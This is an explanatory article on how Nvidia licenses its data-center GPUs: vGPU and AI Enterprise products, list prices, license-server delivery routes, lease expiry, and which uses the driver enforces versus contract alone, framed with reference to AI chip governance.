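# Nvidia GPU license servers and the throttling of unlicensed GPUs

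## What Nvidia licenses and why a GPU asks for a license

Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and that data centers use for graphics and artificial intelligence. A customer pays once for the hardware of a data-center GPU, but some uses require a software license at extra cost. Most of these licenses are for virtualization, which means running several separate computers as software on one physical server. Nvidia's driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU, requests a license from a server on the network and holds it for a limited time. If the driver doesn't receive a license, it slows the GPU down.

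This arrangement interests people who study the governance of AI chips because some proposals would make such chips depend on a renewable license to operate at all. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already runs a time-limited license for GPU functions as an ordinary commercial service. The license can apply to chips as capable as the H100, which AI developers use to train models, and it affects computation as well as graphics. According to the *Licensing* page for Nvidia's AI virtualization software, compute performance falls to an idle level until the driver obtains a valid license. However, within its AI software suite, Nvidia requires the license system only for the virtualization drivers, so a customer who runs an H100 without them needs no license server.

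### Virtual machines and virtual GPUs

A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software. It has its own operating system and programs, which run as if they had their own processor, memory and disk. The physical server is called the host, and the virtual machines on it are called guests. A program on the host, the hypervisor, divides the hardware among the guests. This lets a company run dozens of office desktops on one server, or rent out parts of the server to different customers.

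Sharing a GPU takes two more pieces of Nvidia software. The host driver, which Nvidia calls the Virtual GPU Manager, works with the hypervisor and presents one physical GPU as several virtual GPUs (vGPUs). Each guest has a guest driver, which operates its vGPU much as it would operate a physical card. According to Nvidia's *Overview* of the compute version, every vGPU receives a fixed amount of the card's memory at creation, and that memory stays reserved until the vGPU is deleted.

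vGPUs can share the processing cores in more than one way. With time-slicing, they take turns on the same cores. Some GPUs also offer Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which partitions the hardware so that each guest has its own cores and the guests run in parallel. Two server cards from the recent Blackwell generation combine the methods, letting several guests take turns inside one partition.

In the vGPU type name H100-80C, H100 is the physical GPU, 80 is the vGPU's memory in gigabytes, and C marks a compute type. The letter matters for licensing because the guest driver uses the vGPU type to choose which license to request.

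An administrator can also have the hypervisor assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which Nvidia calls GPU pass-through. The guest driver then has exclusive use of the GPU. In a bare-metal deployment there is no hypervisor, and the same driver runs directly on the physical host. Both setups can still need a license, so Nvidia is charging for more than GPU sharing. For example, a designer with a whole GPU in pass-through mode needs a license for professional 3D work.

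The licensed client is the virtual machine or physical host whose Nvidia driver requests the license. With vGPUs and pass-through, the client is the guest virtual machine, so an administrator checks whether a shared GPU is licensed by running `nvidia-smi -q` inside the guest, not on the hypervisor.

### The products, how Nvidia counts them and what they cost

Nvidia sells three licensed products for graphics and one for computation.

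NVIDIA Virtual Applications (vApps) is for organizations that stream programs from a shared server, where many people open sessions on one copy of Windows. NVIDIA Virtual PC (vPC) gives each office worker a virtual desktop for browsers, video and ordinary business programs. RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS) is for designers, engineers and others whose software needs professional graphics features or CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general computation on GPUs. Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ* recommends vWS for programs such as AutoCAD, Siemens NX and Petrel. A vWS license also works on a vGPU that requires vPC, and vWS and vPC both entitle their user to vApps.

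The fourth product, vGPU for Compute, is for AI and other numerical work. Nvidia licenses it only through NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a supported collection of AI tools, libraries and frameworks. Nvidia used to sell it separately as Virtual Compute Server, and the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for vGPU software 13 still lists it that way. The driver's status output also still shows the old name, which can confuse an administrator looking for a product that is no longer on the price list. AI Enterprise does not include the graphics products, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*.

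The prices below are list prices in US dollars, taken from Nvidia's packaging guide for the graphics products and its *Pricing* page for AI Enterprise. For the graphics products, Nvidia refers buyers to its partners for a final price.

| Product | Typical use | Unit of purchase | One-year subscription | Perpetual license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vApps | Streamed applications, shared server desktops | Concurrent user | $10 | $20, plus $5 a year for support |
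| vPC | Office desktops | Concurrent user | $50 | $100, plus $25 a year for support |
| vWS | Professional 3D and workstation software | Concurrent user | $250 | $450, plus $100 a year for support |
| vGPU for Compute, within AI Enterprise | AI and numerical computing | Physical GPU | $4,500 | $22,500, including five years of support |

Nvidia counts "concurrent users" differently for desktops and streamed applications. For vPC and vWS, it counts virtual machines running at the same time, so a desktop needs a license once it has started, even if nobody is connected to it. For streamed applications, it counts people in a session. A company therefore needs enough licenses for its busiest moment, including any idle desktops left running. In the FAQ's examples, a company with 500 desktop users, 300 of whom connect at once, needs 300 vPC or vWS licenses, and a company with 1,000 users of streamed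 applications, 600 of whom are in a session at any given time, needs 600 vApps licenses.

Nvidia licenses AI Enterprise by GPU instead. Every GPU in a server that hosts any of the suite's software needs a license, including each GPU on a board with several. An L4 card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for twelve office desktops of two gigabytes each. Twelve vPC subscriptions cost $600 a year at list price, while one AI Enterprise subscription for the same card costs $4,500.

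Customers buy vGPU for Compute licenses per GPU, but the software checks for them per vGPU. Each compute vGPU on a virtual machine needs its own license from the server, while one license covers up to 16 vGPU instances on a single GPU. Nvidia's wording could be confusing, but the company apparently intends that a customer who pays for one GPU can divide it without paying again. With vWS, a virtual machine with several workstation vGPUs needs only one license.

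Longer subscriptions cost less per year. A five-year vWS subscription costs $900, or $180 a year instead of $250. A perpetual vWS license costs $950 with the required five years of support, so it saves money only if the customer keeps using the software after that. Five years of AI Enterprise cost $18,000, the same as four one-year subscriptions. Cloud customers can pay $1 per GPU per hour, which becomes more expensive than a one-year subscription after 4,500 hours, or a little over six months of continuous use. Qualified schools and research institutions pay $50 a year for vWS and a quarter of the list price for AI Enterprise.

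Nvidia includes a five-year AI Enterprise subscription with each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL card, and a three-year subscription with each A800 40GB Active. The customer must activate the subscription with the card's serial number. The term starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server manufacturer, even if the customer has not installed it by then, and Nvidia does not allow customers to change the start date.

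### One virtual machine's day

A license is the right to use one of these products on one client. Nvidia's Licensing Portal records a customer's purchase as an entitlement. An administrator then uses the portal to assign licenses to a license server, which either Nvidia or the customer can host. The server keeps the licenses in a shared pool and does not tie them permanently to particular machines. It lends a license to a client for a fixed time, and this loan is called a lease.

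When an office virtual desktop with a vGPU boots, the guest driver loads and the GPU works at full capability, although it has no license yet. The driver reads the license server's address from a small file called the client configuration token and requests a license. The server takes a license of the right type from the pool and issues a lease with an expiry time. In sample output that Nvidia recorded on 17 June 2025, the lease on an H100 vGPU ran until the following morning. The driver renews the lease at intervals while the machine stays on. When the user shuts the machine down, the driver returns the license, and the server can issue it to another client. Administrators can instead tie the license to the user's login and logout.

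If no license arrives within 20 minutes of boot, the driver begins to restrict the GPU. Nvidia's packaging guide describes the license system as a tool for monitoring usage and planning capacity, and states that vGPU software runs with or without a valid connection to the server. The software does keep running, but an administrator who relied on that statement alone would not expect the loss of performance. The guide's description is more accurate for a few uses, because the contract requires a license for them but no software checks for one.

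### From GRID to the Nvidia License System

Nvidia sold GPU virtualization before it had a license server. The revision history in Nvidia's *GRID Virtual GPU* (2016) dates version 1.0 to December 2013, when the product family was called GRID. The GRID K1 and K2 cards could run vGPUs without a license. With GRID 2.0, on 1 September 2015, Nvidia made vGPU a licensed feature on its Tesla M6 and M60 cards.

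Much of the present design was in place by 2016. Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016) describes a virtual machine that borrows a license at boot, runs at reduced performance until it has one, and returns it at shutdown. According to the guide's August 2016 revision, administrators could set the borrowing period from ten minutes to seven days, with seven days as the default. The three editions at the time were Virtual PC, Virtual Workstation and Virtual Workstation Extended. By version 4.1, the *GRID Licensing Guide* listed Virtual Applications, Virtual PC and Virtual Workstation, which became today's graphics products.

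The license server at that time used technology from Flexera, which supplies licensing tools to software makers. Customers ran the server on their own networks and entered its address in each client's settings. Nvidia replaced it with its own Nvidia License System (NLS), which works with vGPU software version 13.0 (released in 2021) and later. In NLS, the client gets the server's address from the configuration token, which has a digital signature so that the client can detect tampering.

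Customers could use either system with release branches 13 and 14, but version 15.0 required NLS. Nvidia warned in its *Virtual GPU Software R525 for Ubuntu Release Notes* that customers upgrading to 15.0 had to move their licenses to NLS, or their virtual machines would be unable to acquire one. Nvidia ended support for the old server on 31 July 2023 to match the end of branch 11, the last supported branch that could work only with that server. Servers already in customers' data centers kept working in a read-only mode, without security updates.

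The current release is NLS 4.0.0, whose release notes Nvidia last updated on 19 October 2026. It still accepts clients running vGPU software as old as 13.0, although the vGPU software had reached release 21.1 by November. Version 4.0.0 converts the remaining Flexera-era server records on the portal into the current format, and it lets a customer generate a node-locked license, which is a file for one particular machine, without setting up a license server. Nvidia also removed the "advance" leasing mode, which let administrators run several license pools on one server and set conditions on who could draw from each, and converted existing allocations to the standard mode. Older guides still describe the "advance" mode.

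## Which uses are enforced by software and which only by contract

Nvidia's end-user agreement requires a license for more uses than the driver checks. Nvidia enforces the requirement for the unchecked uses only by contract. The customer must work out how many licenses it needs and buy them, but the GPU runs normally even if the customer does not.

The table below follows Nvidia's client licensing guide for vGPU software release 20, with two added rows. That guide covers only the graphics products, so the C-series row comes from Nvidia's licensing page for AI Enterprise. The VMware vSGA row comes from the release 16 guide because Nvidia has since dropped vSGA. The series letter is the last letter of the vGPU type name.

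| Deployment | License required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A-series vGPU (streamed applications) | vApps | Software for one user, contract for the others |
| B-series vGPU (office desktops) | vPC or vWS | Software |
| Q-series vGPU (workstations) | vWS | Software |
| C-series vGPU (AI and numerical computing) | AI Enterprise | Software |
| Pass-through or bare metal, for workstation or professional 3D graphics | vWS | Software |
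| Pass-through or bare metal, for PC-level applications | vApps | Contract only |
| Microsoft RemoteFX vGPU | vPC | Contract only |
| VMware vSGA (release 16 guide) | vPC | Contract only |

RemoteFX is Microsoft's own method of sharing a GPU among virtual machines, and vSGA is VMware's. The guide also has rows for Microsoft DDA and VMware vDGA, which are other names for pass-through and follow the same rules.

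### How the driver knows what to check

Nvidia does not explain why it checks some uses and not others, but the driver's settings suggest part of the answer. A whole physical GPU has no vGPU type to determine which license the driver needs, so the administrator has to declare its use through a setting called `FeatureType`. In Nvidia's instructions, 2 selects vWS and 0 selects vApps, but the comments in the Linux configuration file describe 0 as the "unlicensed state". The two descriptions are probably equivalent, since Nvidia does not check vApps licenses on physical GPUs and the driver therefore has no license to request.

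A designer could set the value to 0 to avoid paying for vWS, but the GPU would then lose most of its display functions. Under vApps, a physical GPU supports one display, with a maximum resolution of 1280×1024 on Windows or 2560×1600 on Linux. Under vWS, it supports four displays at up to 5120×2880 each, or two at up to 7680×4320. Nvidia can therefore protect sales of vWS, which is more expensive, without checking for vApps licenses.

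With RemoteFX and vSGA, the likely reason is that the guest uses a graphics driver from Microsoft or VMware, so it has no Nvidia driver that could request a license.

### Where the number checked differs from the number owed

A company that streams applications must by contract have one vApps license for each concurrent user, but the software enforces only one on an A-series vGPU. If 40 people share a session host, which is one virtual machine serving many users, the company needs 40 licenses, or $400 a year at list price. The driver requires only one, which costs $10. A company that bought only as many licenses as its server lends out would buy far too few.

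vApps has a low price, but the contract limits its use. *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA vGPU Products* (Nvidia, 2024) restricts vApps users to applications and desktops on a session host. A company that gives each employee a separate virtual desktop needs vPC or vWS.

Virtual machines with several Q-series vGPUs have no such gap: the driver requests one vWS license, and the customer owes only one.

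Under contract-only enforcement, `nvidia-smi -q` reports the product as licensed even though the driver has not taken a license from any server, so this status does not show whether the customer has bought enough licenses. An expiry date beside the status is better evidence that the driver has a license from a server, because such a lease has one. For contract-only uses, the administrator has to compare actual use with the purchase records. A customer whose deployments are all contract-only does not need to run a license server.

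### What backs the contract

Nvidia relies mainly on audits to find unpaid use. The *NVIDIA Software License Agreement* (Nvidia, 2026) requires customers to keep complete records of their use during the agreement and for three years afterward. Nvidia or an independent auditor can inspect these records, normally no more than once a year. A customer that has paid too little owes the difference plus interest of up to 1.5% a month. If the shortfall is more than 5% of the amount payable for the period, the customer also pays Nvidia's reasonable audit costs.

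Suppose a company uses AI Enterprise on 100 GPUs but buys only 90 one-year subscriptions. At list price, it has paid $45,000 less than the $450,000 it owes. Because the shortfall is 10%, it would also have to pay for the audit, and interest could add $675 a month until the debt was paid.

The agreement also lets the seller tell Nvidia about a customer's compliance, and lets the software collect data to check it. Customers who offer the software to others as a service must report who is using it, how much and for how long, if Nvidia asks, up to once a month.

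The agreement also bans customers from bypassing or disabling any technical limitation in the software, which would include the driver's license check. Either side's liability is normally capped at the amount Nvidia received for the product in the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to a customer that breaks this ban or exceeds its license rights.

These penalties could be expensive, but when licensing is enforced only by contract, a customer with too few licenses can keep using the GPU at full performance until somebody notices.

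### What Nvidia enforces in AI Enterprise

Nvidia's page on the license system confirms that, in AI Enterprise, the software check applies only to vGPU for Compute. Like the packaging guide for the graphics products, the page describes the software as running with or without a connection to the license server and doesn't mention the loss of performance. This passage probably dates from an earlier version of the product, because it refers to "per-CPU usage", and Nvidia charged for AI Enterprise by processor socket until April 2023 and has charged by GPU since then, according to its licensing guide (Nvidia, 2023). The more detailed licensing page is a better source on how vGPUs behave.

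An AI server that uses bare metal or pass-through therefore needs no license server. The driver works, and CUDA programs get the GPU's full performance. *When Do You Need an NVIDIA AI Enterprise License with GPU Virtualization?*, a guide from Rafay, which sells GPU management software, also says that standard CUDA work needs no license in either setup, but that the paid parts of AI Enterprise require one.

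One line in the guide for the graphics products seems to contradict this, since it lists vWS as the license for any physical GPU in pass-through mode on Linux. But in the guide's enforcement table, the vWS requirement applies to workstation and professional 3D use, which doesn't include an AI server that only computes.

Nvidia's software used to check pass-through AI servers as well. In the guide for Nvidia vGPU software release 14, pass-through for "compute-intensive virtual servers" required a Virtual Compute Server license. The software enforced one license per virtual machine, while the contract required one for each physical GPU. By release 16, the guide no longer listed this requirement. The lack of a check today is therefore a commercial choice, which matters for any comparison with AI chip operating licenses.

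### What the AI Enterprise contract covers

Much of the software that people run on Nvidia GPUs is free. *Product Specific Terms for NVIDIA AI Products* (Nvidia, 2026) separates free "Community Products" from paid "Enterprise Products". The paid group includes NeMo, a set of tools for building and adapting AI models; Run:ai, which schedules work across GPUs; and most uses of NIMs, which are AI models packaged as ready-to-run services. The terms allow customers to run CUDA and the drivers only on systems with Nvidia chips.

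Nvidia controls access to the paid software mainly when customers download it. The license agreement defines Enterprise Products as software that Nvidia provides through "gated access" to users with a valid contract. After the download, a customer running a NIM on bare metal does not have to lease a license from a server, whereas a customer using a vGPU does.

The same program can be free or paid depending on who uses it and for what. Some NIMs are free on a PC or workstation with an RTX or GeForce GPU, but not on a server that several people use. Members of Nvidia's developer program can use designated enterprise software for internal evaluation, development and testing, but not in production. A license check in the driver would have difficulty distinguishing a test from a production service, so a contract is probably the more practical way to enforce that limit.

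Nvidia's count of GPUs also depends on the contract. Nvidia's AI Enterprise licensing page requires one license for every GPU in the server, while the license agreement counts the physical GPUs in the computing environment "which is accessed by the Enterprise Product". If a customer ran a NIM on two GPUs of an eight-GPU server, the licensing page would require eight licenses, but the customer might argue from the agreement that it owed two. The agreement would probably carry more weight in a dispute because it is, by its own terms, the entire contract between the parties, though a customer could avoid the dispute by buying eight licenses.

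In the cloud, Nvidia counts the GPUs attached to the rented machine, and customers can bring licenses they already own instead of paying by the hour. A server or cloud machine with no Nvidia GPU needs one license to run the paid software, however many processors it has.

Customers can use the subscriptions that come with some GPUs only in the server that contains the card, and can't transfer them to another server. Nvidia also includes AI Enterprise with its complete Hopper-generation DGX systems, but customers have to buy it separately for the newer Blackwell DGX systems.

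### Whether the fee buys function or support

With vGPU for Compute, the customer pays for usable performance, because an unlicensed vGPU is throttled to an idle level and is of little use. On bare metal or with pass-through, the GPU works without AI Enterprise, so the customer pays for the right to use Nvidia's additional software in production, and for support and updates.

Subscribers can file a support case at any hour and should get a first response within four hours, although Nvidia's standard support staff work local business hours. They also receive security patches, corrections and new major versions. Nvidia maintains long-term versions of selected components for up to three years, which helps customers who don't want to change a working system often.

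A customer with a perpetual license who stops paying for support can keep using the last version that support covered, so the yearly fee after the first five years buys only support and updates. When a subscription ends, so does the right to use the software, and the agreement requires the customer to stop using it promptly and destroy its copies. A NIM on bare metal does not require the license system, so Nvidia depends on the customer to comply.

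### Omniverse

Nvidia no longer requires a paid license for Omniverse, its platform for building 3D simulations such as virtual copies of factories. The software has been free for development and production since May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Omniverse Licensing*. Developers can also redistribute what they build with it for free. Previously, development was free but production required an AI Enterprise subscription, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Quietly Makes Omniverse Free for Production Use* (2026).

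Nvidia announced the change in a post on its developer forum, which StorageReview dates to 1 July. Customers still need an AI Enterprise subscription to get support from Nvidia, and everyone else can ask for help on the forum or on Discord. Omniverse customers had used the same license system as vGPU customers, with a server run either by Nvidia or on their own premises. Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)* now says the Omniverse license server is no longer needed and keeps the setup instructions only for reference.

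StorageReview suggests that the Omniverse subscription discouraged developers from starting projects that would eventually need many Nvidia GPUs. This is plausible, since Nvidia earns far more from data-center hardware than from the subscriptions, but Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement.

Nvidia's product terms of 1 April 2026, which predate the change to Omniverse's licensing, list Omniverse under AI Enterprise. According to the Omniverse licensing page, the product terms are part of the governing contract, so a company that plans to redistribute Omniverse should check that the current version of the terms reflects the change.

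### An example with eight GPUs

The table shows what a customer would owe, at one-year list prices, for different uses of a server with eight data-center GPUs. The GPUs support vGPU for Compute and came without bundled subscriptions. "AI Enterprise software" means paid components used in production, and "free software" includes CUDA and the customer's own programs.

| Use of the server | Licenses owed | Yearly cost | Licenses checked |
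|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, free software only | None | $0 | None |
| Bare metal, AI Enterprise software | 8 AI Enterprise | $36,000 | None |
| Pass-through, free software only | None | $0 | None |
| Pass-through, AI Enterprise software | 8 AI Enterprise | $36,000 | None |
| Pass-through to eight 3D workstations | 8 vWS | $2,000 | 8 |
| One full-size compute vGPU per GPU, in eight virtual machines | 8 AI Enterprise | $36,000 | 8 |
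| Four compute vGPUs per GPU, in 32 virtual machines | 8 AI Enterprise, by the agreement's count | $36,000 | One per vGPU |

On bare metal, customers owe either nothing or $36,000 a year depending on the software they choose, and the driver behaves identically in both cases. The same is true of pass-through, whether the administrator assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine or one GPU to each of eight virtual machines. Under the release 14 rules, the software would have enforced one license for the single virtual machine and eight for the eight virtual machines.

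Nvidia does not always enforce more expensive licenses more strictly. With pass-through, the driver checks for a vWS license, which costs $250 a year, but the license system does not check for an AI Enterprise subscription, which costs $4,500.

The last row is the least certain. Nvidia lets one license cover up to 16 vGPU instances on a GPU (10 in release 14), but the software checks for one license per vGPU. Rafay concludes that the customer owes one license per vGPU, or 32 licenses at $144,000 a year. The license agreement supports a count of eight, because it defines a per-GPU license by the number of physical GPUs. However, the agreement doesn't settle how the license server counts the 32 requests. If the server deducted a full license for each request, a customer with eight licenses would have 24 unlicensed virtual machines, and their GPUs would slow down. A customer planning such a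 server should ask Nvidia how the pool counts divided GPUs before buying licenses.

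## How licenses reach the cloud and on-premises servers

A license starts as a purchase record on Nvidia's Licensing Portal and can reach a client in three ways. With the Cloud License Service (CLS), Nvidia runs the license server, and clients contact it over the internet. With the Delegated License Service (DLS), the customer runs the server and transfers the licenses to it in a file. A node-locked license is a file on the client, so the client needs no license server.

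| | CLS | DLS | Node-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server | Nvidia | The customer | No server |
| Connection the client needs | Outbound internet access | The customer's own network | None |
| What the administrator copies | A token to each client | A license file to the server, and a token to each client | A separate license file to each client |
| Earliest vGPU software | 13.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |

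Customers can combine the routes. For example, a company could use CLS for its branch offices and DLS in a data center with no internet access.

### From the order to an allocation

According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Quick Start Guide*, a new customer receives an order confirmation and then needs an Nvidia Enterprise Account to log in to the portal. The portal shows the customer's entitlement, including the products, the number of licenses and their term. Nvidia controls this record. By default, everyone the customer has registered on the portal can use all of its entitlements, but an administrator can divide the entitlements into "virtual groups" so that one department can't use another's licenses.

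The administrator then creates a license allocation by giving it a name and description and choosing how many licenses of each product it will contain. No file leaves the portal at this stage. A company with 300 vPC licenses could put 200 in an allocation for its headquarters and 100 in another for a branch office, or leave some in the entitlement for later.

Since NLS 4.0.0, Nvidia has required an allocation for every product on the portal. Customers for its networking software did not need one before. Nvidia's *Rivermax License Generation Procedure*, written for one of those products, describes a shorter process in which the customer placed an order, received an entitlement certificate by email, logged in and generated a license. According to its release notes, version 4.0.0 also put all entitlements on one page and replaced the old commands for splitting and merging them with allocations.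 The change is smaller for vGPU customers because they already had to create a "license server" on the portal, which was an allocation under another name.

### Delivery to the cloud service

For CLS, the administrator selects "Deploy to CLS" and the licenses become available to clients. Nvidia runs both the portal and the server, so the customer doesn't have to transfer a file between them. Nvidia also maintains the server, so customers normally don't notice updates.

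Each client must be able to reach `api.cls.licensing.nvidia.com` on port 443 to request, renew and return licenses. Windows clients also need port 80 for some returns, and Nvidia's *License System User Guide* for version 3.6.1 lists a different address for that traffic, `api.licensing.nvidia.com`. If a firewall allows only the first address, some Windows machines might receive licenses normally but fail to return them. The client always starts the connection, so the firewall doesn't have to allow incoming connections from the internet. Clients can also connect through an HTTP proxy, but they need vGPU software 15.2 or later if the proxy requires a login.

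### Delivery to a server on the customer's premises

Nvidia supplies the DLS as an appliance, a ready-made package of all the software the license server needs. Customers can run it as a virtual machine, in containers or on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. It needs at least four virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 15 gigabytes of disk space. The customer owns the hardware, but Nvidia restricts access to the software inside the appliance. Customers can update certain open-source libraries in the appliance, but they then lose Nvidia's support for it, and the appliance creates a file that records the change.

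The administrator must register the appliance before the portal can assign an allocation to it. In the standard procedure, the administrator downloads an instance token, a small file that identifies the appliance, and uploads it to the portal. The administrator then chooses "Deploy to DLS", downloads the license file and installs it through the appliance's web page. The appliance never has to contact Nvidia, because the administrator moves both files. Nvidia also offers a command-line tool that does the whole exchange from a computer that can reach both the appliance and the portal.

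If the customer later adds licenses to the allocation, the administrator must download a new file and install it as an update. To return licenses, the administrator removes them on the appliance, exports a return file and uploads it to the portal, which puts the licenses back in the entitlement. An appliance can hold only one allocation at a time, but a CLS server can hold several.

### Registering an air-gapped appliance

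An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, and its operator may not allow files to leave it either. For these sites, the administrator registers the appliance by hand:

1. On the appliance, the administrator selects "Pre-register". This step is irreversible and ends the session.
2. After logging in again, the administrator copies the appliance's ID, name and description.
3. The administrator types these details into the portal and assigns an allocation to the appliance.
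4. The administrator downloads the license file, carries it into the air-gapped network and installs it.

The only information that has to leave the site is three short pieces of text, which the administrator could write on paper.

Before downloading the file, the administrator must tick two boxes, one accepting that the file is valid for up to three years and the other that the customer must keep it until it is on the appliance. The customer can't download this first file again because, according to Nvidia's *License System Quick Start Guide* for version 4.0.0, the system "automatically acknowledges air-gapped registrations". An air-gapped appliance can't confirm to the portal that it has received its file, so the portal probably treats the registration as complete as soon as it has delivered the file.

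An administrator who lost the file before installing it would probably have to delete the appliance from the portal, which returns its licenses to the entitlement, and repeat the registration. It's much easier to keep a second copy until the installation succeeds.

### The client configuration token and the first request

The administrator creates the client configuration token on the portal for CLS or on the appliance for DLS, and copies it to the client. The token contains no license, so all clients that share an allocation can use the same token.

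For a DLS token, the administrator chooses whether clients find the appliance by domain name or IP address, and whether they connect on port 443 or port 8082. Port 443 also carries the appliance's management page, while port 8082 carries only licensing traffic. The administrator can therefore keep ordinary clients away from the management page by choosing 8082 and blocking 443.

The token goes into a folder called `ClientConfigToken`. The driver's installer normally creates this folder, but Nvidia currently lists its absence on some Windows machines as a known issue. With many clients, it may be simpler to keep one copy of the token on a shared network drive. On Windows, the computer's own account needs access to that drive, because the license service starts before anybody logs in. If the folder contains several tokens, the client uses the newest.

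The administrator then restarts the Nvidia service on the client, which makes the first request:

1. The client registers with the server. It does this only once.
2. The server authorizes the client to make license requests, for one hour by default. An administrator can extend this to 24 hours, which reduces the load on the server but makes the checks less frequent.
3. The client requests a license, including data from the token, and the server replies with a lease.

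On the DLS route, all of these messages stay within the customer's network.

If the token contains the wrong server address, every client that uses it fails to get a license, and the client's log shows that the request timed out. The administrator can give all the clients a new token or change the server's address to match the one in the old token. Changing the address may be quicker if there are thousands of clients and no shared folder for the token.

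### Reserving licenses for particular users

The advanced leasing mode, which Nvidia removed in version 4.0.0, let a company divide its licenses into pools. For instance, it could reserve some licenses for staff doing critical work while everyone else drew from a general pool. The client's token carried an identifier for the condition that gave the client access to a pool.

A customer who still wants to reserve licenses can probably create separate allocations, each with its own token. This should be easy on CLS, but an on-premises customer would need a second appliance because each DLS appliance holds only one allocation.

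Customers who used pools should also test their existing tokens. In version 3.6.1, a request failed if it referred only to conditions that the administrator had deleted. Nvidia doesn't explain in the release notes whether old tokens that refer to deleted conditions still work, but creating new tokens would avoid the problem.

### Node-locked files

A node-locked license suits a machine that has no network connection. The administrator enters the MAC address of each client's network adapter and downloads an archive containing a license file for each client and an index matching files to machines. After the administrator copies each file to its client and reboots the client, the driver reads the license directly from the file.

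Before 4.0.0, administrators first had to set up a CLS or DLS server, even though the client would never contact it, and permanently switch the allocation to node-locked mode. Now they generate the files directly on the portal and can return unneeded licenses to the entitlement in the same step. The portal still offers the older method for DLS, labeled "Legacy".

Node-locked licensing is probably practical only for a small number of machines. Each machine needs its own file, and the customer has to do extra work to return its license when it shuts down. A company that relies on 500 employees sharing 300 licenses would lose much of the benefit of sharing.

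### The expiry dates

Several dates limit a license, apart from the expiry of the lease itself.

| Item | How long it lasts | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | The term that the customer bought | The right to use the licenses |
| DLS license file | Three years from download | The appliance's ability to lend licenses from that file |
| Client configuration token | 12 years by default | The client's ability to request licenses with that token |
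| Node-locked file before installation | One year by default | The chance to install it |
| Node-locked license after installation | Until the entitlement ends | The client's license |

Suppose a company buys a five-year vWS subscription that runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. It downloads a DLS license file on 1 March 2027 but doesn't install it until June. The file expires around 1 March 2030, because its three-year term starts at the download. The company must then install a new file, which should last until the subscription ends. The token on its clients works until 2039, so they don't need to be changed in the meantime. If the company also generated a node-locked file on 1 March 2027, it would have to install it by 1 March 2028, and the license would then run until 31 December 2031.

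Customers can choose a different expiry date for a token, and on DLS they can create one that never expires. However, vGPU releases 13.0 to 13.7 and 15.0 to 15.2 don't recognize token dates more than 12 years ahead, so customers with older clients should keep the default. The "no expiry" option for installing a node-locked file sets the date to 31 December 2105. The administrator can't choose when an installed node-locked license ends, because that date always comes from the entitlement.

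The three-year limit on DLS files is more recent than the others. Nvidia introduced it with NLS 3.4.0 as part of a security policy, according to the release notes. Appliances on version 3.3 or earlier can't license clients that run vGPU software 18.0 or later, or AI Enterprise 6.0 or later. Nvidia also tells DLS customers to update their license file before they move to vGPU 18, so a customer with an older file that lacks the limit could apparently keep using it only with older drivers.

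The limit affects even customers who bought perpetual licenses. If they use DLS, they have to return to the portal for a new file at least every three years, so they depend on Nvidia to keep running the portal and providing files. A perpetual node-locked license would presumably keep working without further contact with Nvidia.

Administrators should record the date the DLS license file expires. The portal shows the date, but NLS sends no email alerts unless the customer sets them up. The alerts in version 3.6.1 cover expiring licenses, but Nvidia does not list one specifically for the license file. When the file expires, the appliance presumably stops issuing and renewing leases, and its clients would lose their licenses as their leases ran out.

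### What Nvidia can see and revoke

On CLS, Nvidia's own server handles every request. The portal's lease records include the client's host name, its IP and MAC addresses, the product, and when the client borrowed and released the license. Nvidia can see from these which machines hold licenses and for how long. The records don't show what the GPU is computing, so a model developer and a university running a weather simulation on the same type of vGPU would look much the same.

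The customer's administrator can stop a CLS allocation from lending licenses or release a lease early. Nvidia's guides describe these as tools for customers, but Nvidia runs the server and could presumably use them too. It could also refuse to renew a lease. The GPU would probably not slow down immediately in any of these cases, because the client starts all contact with the server. The client might not detect the change until it next tried to renew, and it could probably keep working until its current lease expired.

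A DLS appliance keeps its lease records on the customer's premises. Nvidia can see on the portal which licenses are allocated to each appliance, but not how many clients are using them. Nvidia receives usage records only if the customer exports and uploads them, for example to get help with a fault. Otherwise, Nvidia would have to use its right to audit the customer.

Nvidia also has no connection through which it could cancel licenses on a DLS appliance. An administrator can delete an appliance in the portal and recover its licenses, a feature Nvidia intended for appliances that have failed. An appliance that still worked would receive no notice of the deletion, so it could presumably keep lending licenses until its file expired, while the customer assigned the same licenses to another server. This would break the contract, but the software might not prevent it for up to three years.

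An administrator can't remove an allocation from a CLS server while clients hold licenses from it. With DLS, the portal can't check whether clients hold licenses, so it permits the removal, but the appliance won't install another allocation while they still do. Nvidia also keeps some influence over the appliance because a few recovery operations require a token from the portal.

Nvidia has the least control over node-locked licenses. It can record the machine and product for which the customer generated a license file, but it can't see whether the machine is in use. The one-year installation limit is meant to prevent misuse of unused files and has no effect once the license is on the client. An administrator can release a node-locked license on the server for use on another machine, but an offline client wouldn't be notified, and its license would probably keep working until the entitlement's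 original end date.

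## Leases, renewal and operation without a connection

A client's GPU works normally until its lease expires, even if the license server or the network is down. The length of the lease and the timing of renewals therefore determine how long the GPU keeps its full performance during an outage. Node-locked licenses have no lease, so the settings below don't affect them.

### From boot to return

An administrator can make the driver request a license at login instead of at boot by setting `EnableLicenseOnLogin` to 1 in the Windows registry or to TRUE in the Linux file `gridd.conf`. A desktop then doesn't take a license from the pool while it waits for its user. However, the driver still counts the 20 minutes of unrestricted use from boot. If a desktop started at 6:00 and its user logged in at 9:00, the GPU would presumably be running slowly by then, and would return to full speed when the license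 arrived.

If the first request fails, the driver keeps trying. In a log in Nvidia's client licensing guide for release 16, a virtual machine started while the server was unreachable. It retried every 12 to 18 seconds and received a license 71 seconds after the first failure. In a second log, the client could reach the server but no license was free, so the client retried about every 100 seconds. Both logs date from 2018, when customers still ran the Flexera-era server, so the intervals may have changed.

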